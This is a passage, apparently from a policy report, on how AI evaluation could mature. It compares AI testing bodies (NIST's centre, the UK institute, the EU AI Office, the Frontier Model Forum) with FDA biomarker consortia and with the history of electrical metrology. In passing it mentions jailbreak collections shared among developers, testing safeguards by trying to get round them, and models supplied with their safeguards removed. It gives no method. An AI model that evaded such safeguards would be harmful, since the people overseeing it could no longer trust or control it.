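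One worry is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products. A regular meeting of rivals gives them a chance to do both, so the host has to keep prices, sales plans and launch dates off the agenda.

Regulators advise a consortium on its plans but don't vote on them, because they will later have to judge the result. FDA staff also aren't allowed to discuss confidential information from companies' applications, according to Maxfield and colleagues. So an FDA scientist who knows that a marker failed in one company's unpublished trial can't warn the consortium about it.

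### The Critical Path Institute

Woosley's organisation, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), is an independent nonprofit founded in response to the FDA's Critical Path programme. It began in Tucson, Arizona, in 2005 with six employees. One of its consortia developed the seven kidney-injury markers that the FDA accepted in 2008. C-Path's *Annual Report* (2025) lists more than 160 staff, 26 consortia and programmes, more than 700,000 patient records, and over 1,600 participants from companies, universities, agencies and patient groups.

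C-Path also counts 41 tools that regulators have endorsed, about twice as many as the FDA had qualified in total by January 2026. Its count includes endorsements from other countries' agencies and probably letters of support, in which an agency encourages further study of a promising tool without accepting it for use.

The institute's revenue in the year to June 2025 was $46.9 million. The FDA provided $20.7 million, or 43 percent of its funding, according to C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025). The rest came from non-government sources, including company fees and foundations. In slides from October 2024, C-Path had put the FDA's share at 54 percent. The share fell because the other funding grew from $16.4 million to $27.3 million while the FDA's contribution hardly changed.

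Having several funders has helped C-Path survive. When government money shrank, Woosley's successor changed the rules so that drug companies' fees could cover overheads as well as research, as Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model* reported. But the more a host depends on its members' fees, the harder it becomes to refuse them. C-Path protects its neutrality partly by declining to discuss individual products with companies or regulators.

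### Total kidney volume

In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, the most common inherited kidney disease, cysts enlarge the kidneys for decades before kidney function declines. Regulators used to accept only two outcomes in trials of drugs to slow such diseases, kidney failure or a doubling of blood creatinine, which corresponds to losing about 57 percent of kidney function. A trial in patients young enough to benefit could take more than a decade, so drug companies were reluctant to start one.

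Doctors can measure total kidney volume with a scan long before kidney function declines, but it was hard to show that this measurement predicts what happens to patients. A careful US study called CRISP had followed 241 people, only 24 of whom reached kidney failure in ten years, far too few for a reliable prediction.

The PKD Foundation, a patient charity, began working with the FDA on the problem in 2007 and paid for the project. A formal consortium, hosted by C-Path, followed in 2010. Its participants included kidney specialists and staff from the drug companies Otsuka, Pfizer and Genzyme. The Polycystic Kidney Disease Outcomes Consortium's *Qualification of Total Kidney Volume as a Prognostic Biomarker* (2014) explains how the consortium combined data from the two phases of CRISP with patient registries from Emory University, the Mayo Clinic and the University of Colorado. The sources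 recorded their data differently, so the consortium first had to write a common data standard for the disease. The combined database held 2,355 patients with at least one kidney volume measurement, and the records went back more than 40 years.

Many records were incomplete. The consortium's main analysis used 1,140 patients, of whom 361 lost 30 percent of their kidney function. Larger kidneys, in combination with age and current kidney function, predicted this loss.

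The FDA then did its own analysis, described in its *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*. Its statisticians removed patients who were unlikely to enter a trial, such as young children, which left 925. When a patient had several kinds of scan, the statisticians used the most accurate one, whereas the consortium had averaged them. They also tested their predictions on a separate dataset that was not public. Kidney volume still improved the predictions, but in one check the improvement over age and kidney function alone was modest.

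The agency gives figures for a trial in people aged 20 to 50 with fairly good kidney function. If a company did not select patients by kidney volume, it would need to enrol about 1,105 for 100 of them to lose 30 percent of their kidney function within three years without treatment. If it enrolled only patients whose kidneys exceeded one litre, it would need about 909, but it would have to screen about 2,450 people to find them, instead of 1,300. The company would therefore screen 1,150 more people to avoid following about 200 patients for three years.

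The consortium sent the FDA its letter of intent in January 2012 and finished its final submission in March 2014, after several rounds of comments. The European Medicines Agency accepted the marker in 2015, and the FDA followed in September 2016 (Brennan, 2016, *Total Kidney Volume Qualified as a Biomarker by FDA for ADPKD Trials*). Both agencies accepted it for choosing trial patients who were likely to get worse. The consortium had also wanted to predict kidney failure and the 57 percent loss of function, but the FDA found too few cases within the length of a practical trial to analyse either.

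The project's larger success came in 2018, 11 years after it began, when the FDA decided that kidney volume could serve as the main outcome in trials for accelerated approval, a provisional approval that companies must later confirm. A company could then test whether a drug slows kidney growth without waiting for the kidneys to fail.

### Paying project by project

The PKD Foundation had an obvious reason to pay for the kidney work, but the Biomarkers Consortium has to find sponsors for each project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA and the drug industry's trade association founded the consortium in 2006, and it is part of the foundation that supports the NIH. Specialists discuss possible projects and companies then fund them jointly, according to *The need for a network to establish and validate predictive biomarkers*.

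One of the Biomarkers Consortium's projects continued C-Path's work on kidney injury. C-Path had the rat data, and the Biomarkers Consortium had a way to raise money for human studies. The two consortia and a European partner set out to adapt the rat markers for use in people, which led to the panel that the FDA qualified in 2018.

Project funding lets companies know what they are buying and stops a consortium from continuing after its members lose interest. It is less suited to work that nobody wants to sponsor, such as maintaining a database between projects or checking an accepted marker against new drugs. An AI test would need much of this work, because someone has to replace leaked questions and repeat the validation on new models.

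### What exists for AI

The NIST AI Consortium is the largest AI counterpart. NIST set it up in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it brought together more than 280 organisations, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 NIST renamed it, invited new members and announced six task groups. The groups cover draft testing standards, the annotation of AI risks, evaluation methods, the limitations of generative AI, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, said work would resume in earnest in August.

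Members contribute expertise, products, data or models under a cooperative research agreement. A federal laboratory can provide staff and equipment under such an agreement but can't pay its partners, so members largely bear their own costs. The agreement also prescribes the only statement members may make about their participation, which includes a disclaimer that NIST doesn't endorse their products. This is a useful safeguard against companies that join for publicity.

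The consortium's plans are clearer than its results. Its standards group is to produce "zero drafts", early versions of standards for private standards bodies to develop. By March 2026 NIST had published outlines of two, one on testing and one on documentation, according to its presentation to advisers (NIST, 2026). A consortium of this size is good for collecting comments on a draft, but a company is unlikely to show its most sensitive test results to hundreds of other organisations.

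The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the industry pays for it. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's director told Congress that the forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

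This is the closest thing in AI to rival drug companies pooling their safety data. Because the group is small, its members can share things they couldn't share in a larger one. However, outsiders can't tell how much each company has contributed or whether the shared datasets are any good. In February 2026, the forum said it hoped to publish more about these resources later in the year and planned to try sharing with other AI companies.

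MLCommons, an engineering consortium of chip makers, AI companies and universities, has come closest to a finished public test. Companies pay dues and contribute engineers' time. The consortium began with benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, and in December 2024 it released AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Messing used to compare judges. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret. Its members have pooled their labour more than their confidential data, so AILuminate can compare models' responses to the same prompts but can't show whether a better score means less harm.

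NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing private data. The project is about evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher analyse a dataset without seeing or copying it. The researcher writes the analysis, the owner approves it and runs it on its own computers, and only the approved result comes back.

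In an AI evaluation, a hospital could test a model on patient records without giving them to the developer. The announcement describes planned research, and NIST intends to use the findings in voluntary standards. Differences between evaluators' scores will be harder to explain with software. In the International Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes found out why their scores differed by sharing code and reading transcripts together. Evaluators who receive only a score can't do this, so the owner would have to let a trusted person inspect at least some of the answers.

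Unlike the kidney consortium, none of these four efforts has an agency that agreed at the start to review its evidence and could accept the result for everyone to use.

### How consortia fail

Consortium members tend to share the data they lose least by giving away. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010) shows that when C-Path started a consortium on Alzheimer's and similar diseases, companies pooled records from patients in the placebo or control groups of their trials. These records help researchers predict how a disease develops without revealing how well a company's drug works. But to find out whether a drug that improves a marker also helps patients, researchers need data on treated patients, such as the data from the trial which showed that drugs for extra heartbeats were killing people.

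An AI consortium could make the same mistake by pooling thousands of old jailbreaks that every member has already fixed. The dataset would be large, but it would be a poor guide to whether a test can find new weaknesses.

Sponsors can also shape a test to suit themselves, even without meaning to. Each company would know roughly how its own model did on every proposed question, and would more readily judge the ones it failed to be unfair. If every member could veto questions, the test might be left with only those that all their models already handled safely. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* raises the related concern that the regulator may appear biased if it works closely with particular companies.

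The kidney project guarded against this well because the FDA questioned some of the consortium's assumptions, replaced them with its own and checked the result on separate data. An AI consortium could do something similar by giving its raw results to an outside group that has its own secret questions and models. The companies should have no say in what that group publishes.

A third danger is that the members produce a sound test that no regulator wants. *Delivering regulatory impact from consortium-based projects* warns that forming a consortium doesn't guarantee success, because members have to agree on an objective and often have different priorities. Of the 77 biomarker procedures at the European Medicines Agency between 2008 and 2020, nine ended in an opinion qualifying a marker, although some applicants had asked only for advice.

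The European Medicines Agency's *EMA Industry standing group* (2026) recommends that consortia start planning for regulators while still designing the project. They should draft a context of use, compare their planned evidence with what regulators have accepted before, and budget for regulatory advice. The agency says it has limited resources to take part. An AI consortium has a harder task because it has no earlier regulatory decisions to study.

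### What AI companies would have to pool

Incident records would help researchers find out whether a test predicts harm. A useful record would describe what the model did, which safeguards were in place and how the model had scored before release. Records of near misses would help too, because serious incidents may be too rare at any one company to show a pattern, much as kidney failure was in CRISP. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that the aviation and nuclear energy industries have experience sharing such information, and that the AI industry's own arrangements are still at an early stage.

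A company that reports an incident risks being sued, attracting bad publicity and exposing its users' conversations. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. A neutral host could remove names and combine records from several companies, but a well-known incident would still be easy to recognise.

Failed evaluations are equivalent to failed drug trials. They include tests that missed an ability users later discovered, tests whose answers had leaked, and graders that turned out to be wrong. Companies can currently waste months repeating a rival's mistake. Sharing these failures would be fairly cheap, but it could embarrass a company that had relied on a flawed test to justify a release. Some details, such as a prompt that brought out a dangerous ability, would also be unsafe to publish.

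Intermediate models, the copies that developers save during training, would be the most valuable contribution and the hardest to obtain. If six companies each provided ten, there could be 60 models, about as many as a regulator might need to check a chemistry test's false-negative rate. However, copies from one training run are not independent, and many might not be dangerous. If each model needed an uplift study with 100 novices, the project would take 6,000 volunteers plus a comparison group, which is a strong reason to share the cost.

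No company will readily give its rivals these copies, which could reveal how it trains its models. Early copies may also lack the safeguards that developers add later, so their theft would be especially dangerous. Each company could instead keep the copies on its own servers, let the host's volunteers use them through a chat window, and release only the results. The host would need a way to confirm that the company had connected the volunteers to the right model.

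Antitrust law is a further obstacle. In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a group that generally favours less regulation, replied by asking for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Developing a test together is probably easier to defend than agreeing on how to act on the results. If the same companies agreed not to release any model that scored above 40 percent, they would be jointly deciding when products reach the market, which is much closer to what the law forbids. Drug companies rarely face this problem, because the regulator decides what evidence is good enough for approval. Until an AI regulator can do the same, a consortium would be safer publishing the test and its error rates and leaving each company to set and defend its own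 threshold.

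## What NIST and the AI institutes have built

A consortium can develop a test, but someone has to maintain it after the project's funding ends. National institutes do this for physical measurements. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and manufacturers rely on its calibrations partly because they expect it to still exist in twenty years.

An institute for measuring AI would need enough money, skilled staff, access to the models, and a mandate that outlasts the minister who wrote it. It would also need enough independence to publish results that its government or a developer dislikes. No public body that now tests AI has all of these.

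### The US centre

The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign competitors. A later executive order directed the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Newer documents therefore refer to "SI". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

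NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Other countries have trusted NIST's measurements even though it has always tried to help American industry. But a European regulator could reasonably hesitate to rely on a reassuring test result from a body that is also supposed to resist European regulation.

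The centre's mandate is not secure either. One commerce secretary set up the centre and the next rewrote its tasks, so a third could rewrite them again. Its leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director has also run the centre since then.

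The centre's main strength is its access to models, which is very good for a body that has no power to require it. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can test for capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and the participation of specialists from other agencies.

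### What the money buys

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes instructions to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" on the centre. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asking for more money count the $10 million as part of the $55 million. That leaves about $45 million for AI work elsewhere at NIST, much of it in the Information Technology Laboratory.

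The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's funds at about $15 million a year, including a share of a $10 million government loan. It also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The table below divides several budgets by that figure to give the number of technical employees each could fund. These numbers are upper limits, because a real budget also has to cover computing and contractors.

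| Budget | $ million a year | Most staff it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2026 appropriation | 10 | 29 |
| US centre, including the loan | 15 | 43 |
| US centre, government's request for 2027 | 28 | 80 |
| UK institute, from ABC News' comparison | about 80 | about 230 |
| US centre, IFP's estimate of what it needs | 84 | 240 |

The FDA's research office for medical devices runs about 150 projects. If the US centre spent its whole appropriation on technical staff, it could staff 29 projects with one person each.

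IFP based its $84 million estimate on conversations with people at leading AI evaluation organisations and a comparison of staff numbers at similar bodies. A centre with $26 million could run basic tests and write baseline standards, but would have to drop many of its secondary tasks. Even the larger figure may be too low. IFP assumes that a set of evaluations, once built, can run for many years before major updates, whereas Epoch AI found that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. A centre that had moved its engineers to other work would soon need them back to update its evaluations.

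The government has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre is supposed to develop its guidelines with the rest of NIST, so the laboratory cuts may offset part of its increase. In November, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

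IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could help pay for fellowships and joint projects. The Critical Path Institute has taken industry money and still produced tools that regulators accept. But it avoids discussing individual products, while the centre exists partly to test them, so relying on money from the companies whose models it tests would be riskier for the centre.

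### Who decides, and who may see the results

The president gave the leading role on cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The agencies must consult NIST when designing this system, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA consults about a particular model. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

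Thirty days is enough for automated tests but very short for a human uplift study. Two weeks of work by novices would take up nearly half of that time, and recruiting them and analysing the results would have to fit in the rest.

In August a White House official said the details of the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final, but did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still not public in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

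Evaluators have good reasons to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, because developers could train on them and some might help an attacker. NIST's own AI Technology Evaluation programme keeps its data from developers but still intends to publish the metric, score and uncertainty. When the metric and threshold are secret too, outsiders can't tell how large the error is or whether a second laboratory would get the same answer.

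The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would supply the missing second laboratory but add some delay. It would help the public less, because they would still have to take the result on trust.

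The centre at NIST has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

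Defenders of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, and a test result is of little use if no one with authority reads it. But the move could also let officials who want a model released, or want to avoid a quarrel with its developer, soften or delay an unwelcome finding. ABC News reports that critics fear this.

Outsiders can check the centre's work most easily when it publishes, and it now publishes less. In June the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. Some publication has continued. The centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST announced its draft on uplift studies in late November. But if the centre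 publishes findings on Chinese models and not on American ones, readers can't compare the two, and they will suspect that politics determined which results they saw.

### What NIST asks evaluators to do

NIST's general guidance on running benchmarks is AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. The draft advises them to define their objective and select a benchmark that suits it, then run the test, and then analyse and report the results.

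The International Network later took three principles for test design from this draft: comparability between models or over time, external validity (the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model), and cost control. These principles often conflict. A bank choosing a model for customer service could test it on long, realistic conversations, but these cost more to run and grade than short questions, so the bank would have to use fewer of them and accept a wider interval around the score.

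NIST asked for comments on which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging, a sign that the field is young. The comment period ended on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the Network's guide still linked to the draft in July.

AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release, the counterpart of collecting reports of a drug's side effects. NIST used workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and difficulties. Evaluators can learn about these from the report, but it doesn't include a procedure to follow.

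NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, a draft from August 2026, describes how an organisation can build tests around its own objectives. According to NIST, the organisation designs an assessment in four stages. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. For instance, a hospital that wanted to buy software for summarising patients' notes might have doctors use it on old cases and record how many mistakes the doctors missed.

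An assessment that a hospital designs for itself suits it well, because it measures the hospital's own doctors doing their own work. But a second hospital would probably design a different assessment, and the two results would not be comparable. NIST therefore has one programme that gives every model the same test and another that helps each organisation build its own test. It needs both, but neither programme yet provides a way to use results from one to predict results in the other.

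### The UK, the European Union and Asia

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced of the national institutes described here. Its budget is about eight times that of the American centre, according to ABC News. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which has hired one of the institute's strategists as its chief executive, says the institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested unreleased models. Both depend on developers' agreement for such access.

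The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which includes many public benchmarks. Shared software saves a new laboratory months of programming and removes some accidental differences between laboratories. Institutes should still check important results with separate software, as Korea and Singapore did.

The institute is part of a government department that also promotes the use of AI, and ministers can change its direction. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". So far it has had more money and steadier support than the American centre, but no firmer legal guarantee of independence.

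The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, and its mandate comes from the AI Act, which ministers can't rewrite on their own. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself if it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, source code or other technical means, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

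These powers provide access but don't establish how to test. A company facing a fine will question every weakness in the test, including how the evaluators chose the prompt, how they graded the answers and whether another laboratory could reproduce the score. The AI Office therefore needs an agreed error estimate more than an institute whose findings have no legal consequences does. It also writes guidance, judges evaluators and enforces the law, much as the FDA does.

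Singapore's institute is based at a university, Nanyang Technological University, and Japan's at a government agency for information technology. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, but they have done much of the work in the joint exercises. Many of these exercises used open-weight models, which an institute can test without anyone's permission. Singapore has also produced Moonshot, another package of evaluation software, and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Testing open-weight models and building tools are sensible ways for a small institute to contribute to measurement science, because it doesn't first have to negotiate access to the newest models.

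### The International Network and its guide

These bodies and those of Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

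The new name describes work all the members can agree on, though they want different things from it. The British announcement presents the Network as a way to build public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". In metrology, governments with different aims have long agreed on how to calculate an error.

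According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, estimate uncertainty and check transcripts for faults. They had not settled how evaluators should test whole AI systems as opposed to models, which details evaluators should keep secret, or how flexible a reporting template should be. The template's flexibility matters because two laboratories' results are hard to compare if each leaves out different details.

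In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Its advice is sound and addresses the problems found in the joint exercises. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves, check that the benchmark still distinguishes between the best models, and compare the automated grader's results with human grading on a representative sample. They should grade every model the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do. They should also record every change they make and how it affected the results.

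The guide leaves out a great deal:

- building a new evaluation
- interpreting the results
- testing agents
- testing safeguards by trying to get round them
- measuring propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- running human uplift studies

If a developer wants to know whether its model could help novices make a chemical weapon, the guide would help it run a set of chemistry questions properly. The developer would need to look elsewhere for help with writing the questions, testing whether the safeguards hold, measuring how much the model helps novices, and deciding what score should delay the release.

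The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first. For some of the other kinds of test, it suggests outside sources, such as a protocol from the evaluation group METR for agents and advice from the research organisation RAND for uplift studies. Writing down the settled parts first is reasonable, but governments mostly want answers about the parts the guide omits. The worst omission is interpretation, because every other kind of test needs it too.

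### Whether voluntary access is enough

All the national institutes described here depend on developers' cooperation, at least for unreleased models. One view is that voluntary cooperation is enough for a science of measurement. Metrology has mostly developed that way. NIST is not a regulator, and companies use its reference materials because they need accurate results. The clinical laboratories in the first comparison in 1946 were volunteers. Even at the FDA, using the catalogue of regulatory science tools is voluntary.

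Cooperation may also bring better access than compulsion would. A developer has less reason to consult its lawyers before lending the government a model without safeguards if it knows the centre can't fine it. Some developers see an advantage in the arrangement. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

The opposite view is that the FDA's science grew because companies had to submit evidence. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug works before selling it, so the FDA sees every company's failures, including unpublished ones. The requirement also gives companies a reason to support better tests, as some did with kidney volume. No AI developer in the United States has to give a regulator comparable evidence before releasing a model.

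Voluntary evidence is also incomplete in ways that are hard to correct. Suppose two models get the same score on a cyber test, but after release one developer reports nine serious incidents and the other reports none. The test may have missed a real difference between the models, or the second developer may not have looked for incidents or may not have reported those it found. More testing by the government centre would not show which explanation was right.

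ABC News contrasts AI with cars, which the US road safety agency crashes into walls before publishing the results. The agency can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's cooperation. Anyone can also pay to use a chatbot, but only after its release and only with safeguards in place. To get earlier access or a version without safeguards, the government has to ask the developer.

However, the history of the FDA doesn't entirely support the case for compulsion. The law had required companies to submit evidence of effectiveness for more than 40 years when the agency complained of outdated tools in 2004. That requirement had given the FDA a great deal of data and companies a reason to care about the results, but it had not produced better tests. The agency needed a separate research programme, with its own staff and money, to develop them.

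The two views are therefore right about different parts of the work. Voluntary access is enough for estimating a score's error, comparing laboratories or checking a grader, because these tasks need only a few models, many of which can be open-weight. But finding out whether a score predicts harm requires records from every developer, including those with bad results to report, so voluntary access is not enough.

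Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. If the office also collects those models' evaluation scores from before release, it could start to test which evaluations predict serious incidents. It will have to protect companies' secrets, but it could publish combined results, as the FDA has done with failed drugs. To do the same, the American centre would need either a similar law or unusually complete commitments from developers.

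## How long electrical and radiation measurement took

The government bodies that test AI are at most about three years old. Other branches of measurement took far longer to become reliable. With both electricity and X-rays, people depended on quantities for decades before they could measure them well.

The table gives the dates of five milestones in each field. "Ionizing radiation" is radiation with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, such as X-rays and the gamma rays from radium.

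| Milestone | Electrical resistance | Ionizing radiation |
|---|---|---|
| First practical use | About 1840 (telegraph) | 1896 (medical X-rays) |
| Countries agree on a unit | 1881 | 1928 |
| National laboratories have working standards | 1887 to 1901 | Mid-1920s in Germany, about 1928 in the US |
| National standards agree | 1910, to about 0.001 percent | 1931, to about 1 percent |
| Most ordinary laboratories or hospitals are accurate enough | By the 1950s | 2000s |

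Most of these changes were gradual, so the dates are approximate. The last date for electricity is the least certain because it is based on the spread of private calibration laboratories, not on tests of their work.

### From rival wires to the ohm

Telegraph companies needed to measure resistance, which is how strongly a wire opposes an electric current. When the insulation of an undersea cable failed, for example, current leaked into the water. An engineer on shore could work out how far away the leak was by measuring the resistance of the wire up to that point and dividing it by the resistance of one mile of cable.

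Jayson's *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System* (2015) recounts that each company had its own standard of resistance. Examples in the magazine Electronics World (1964) include a foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains, a mile of No. 16 copper wire and a kilometre of iron wire 4 millimetres thick. Engineers in Germany used the Siemens unit, the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. The Siemens unit differs from today's ohm by about 6 percent. If a cable's makers and its repair crew unknowingly used units that far apart, the crew would search 30 miles away from a fault that was 500 miles along the cable. Even copies of the Siemens unit differed by 1 or 2 percent.

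The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on standards of electrical resistance in 1861. Grant and Thompson, in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, attribute this largely to the needs of undersea telegraphy. The committee wanted a unit that did not depend on a particular piece of wire. The German scientists Gauss and Weber had already shown how to measure electrical quantities in terms of length, mass and time. The committee called units of this kind "absolute", and in 1863 recommended an absolute ohm. In the system it chose, resistance has the dimensions of a speed, and one ohm is a billion centimetres per second, or one "earth quadrant" (the distance from the equator to the pole) per second.

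To find a coil's resistance in these terms, the committee spun it in the earth's magnetic field. This produced a current in the coil, which deflected a small magnet hanging at the centre. A lower resistance gave a larger deflection. The strength of the earth's field did not matter, because a stronger field produced more current but also pulled the magnet back harder. The committee could therefore calculate the resistance from the coil's dimensions, its speed and the angle of the magnet.

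The committee then sent copies of its standard to laboratories in several countries. Laboratories with good copies could agree with one another, but their copies all had the same error, so comparing them could not reveal it. When Lord Rayleigh and Eleanor Sidgwick measured the unit again, they found that it was 0.9865 of an earth quadrant per second, or 1.35 percent too small. In *On the specific resistance of mercury* (1883), they nevertheless advised against abandoning the old unit while experimenters still disagreed about its true value. This was sensible, because anyone who had used the shared unit could correct their results once the size of the error was settled.

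### Recipes, national laboratories and quantum standards

An international congress in Paris adopted the committee's units in 1881. By then, electric light and power had created a need to measure current and voltage as well as resistance. Absolute measurements were too slow and difficult for most laboratories, according to *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949), a history from the US National Bureau of Standards. Because no national laboratory yet existed to do the work for them, they needed a procedure that someone working alone could follow.

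The congress chose a column of mercury, which is easy to purify, as the standard of resistance. It fixed the cross-section at one square millimetre and left the length to be decided later, according to the Hungarian journal *Technikatörténeti szemle* (1978). An international commission then set the length at 106 centimetres. By the Chicago congress in 1893, specialists thought 106.3 centimetres, about 0.3 percent longer, was closer to the absolute ohm.

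An electric current passing through a solution of silver nitrate deposits silver on the inside of a platinum cup, and the amount depends on the current and the time. In 1892 a British Association meeting set one ampere as the current that deposits 0.001118 grams of silver per second, or about 4 grams an hour. A laboratory could therefore measure a current by weighing the silver and timing the deposit.

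The Chicago congress treated the recipes and the absolute units as equivalent, and the US Congress wrote both into law in 1894. But more accurate measurements soon showed that the two differed. The Chicago congress had also given separate recipes for the ohm, the ampere and the volt. By Ohm's law, one ampere through one ohm should produce exactly one volt, but three independent recipes were unlikely to match that exactly. After an argument that Silsbee calls violent, a conference in London in 1908 kept the recipes for the ohm and the ampere and derived the volt from them.

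The new national laboratories did much of the work that exposed these differences. Germany founded its laboratory in 1887, Britain its National Physical Laboratory in 1899–1900, and the US its National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in 1901. In the spring of 1910, scientists from Britain, France and Germany took their coils and standard cells (batteries with a very steady voltage) to Washington to compare with the American ones. The British and German ohms differed by only 10 parts per million. The American volt was off by 852 parts per million, and the Bureau corrected it on 1 January 1911.

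The silver method was less successful. Some laboratories wrapped one electrode in filter paper to catch loose particles, and their deposits were about 150 parts per million heavier than other laboratories' deposits. The scientists in Washington wanted more experiments before completing the recipe, and no one ever officially adopted a complete version.

After 1911 the laboratories relied on groups of coils and cells to preserve the agreed values. Comparing the cells with each other could reveal a drift in one of them but not a drift they all shared, so the Bureau looked for outside checks. It found, for instance, that silver experiments in 1912 and 1931 gave the same volt to within 10 parts per million.

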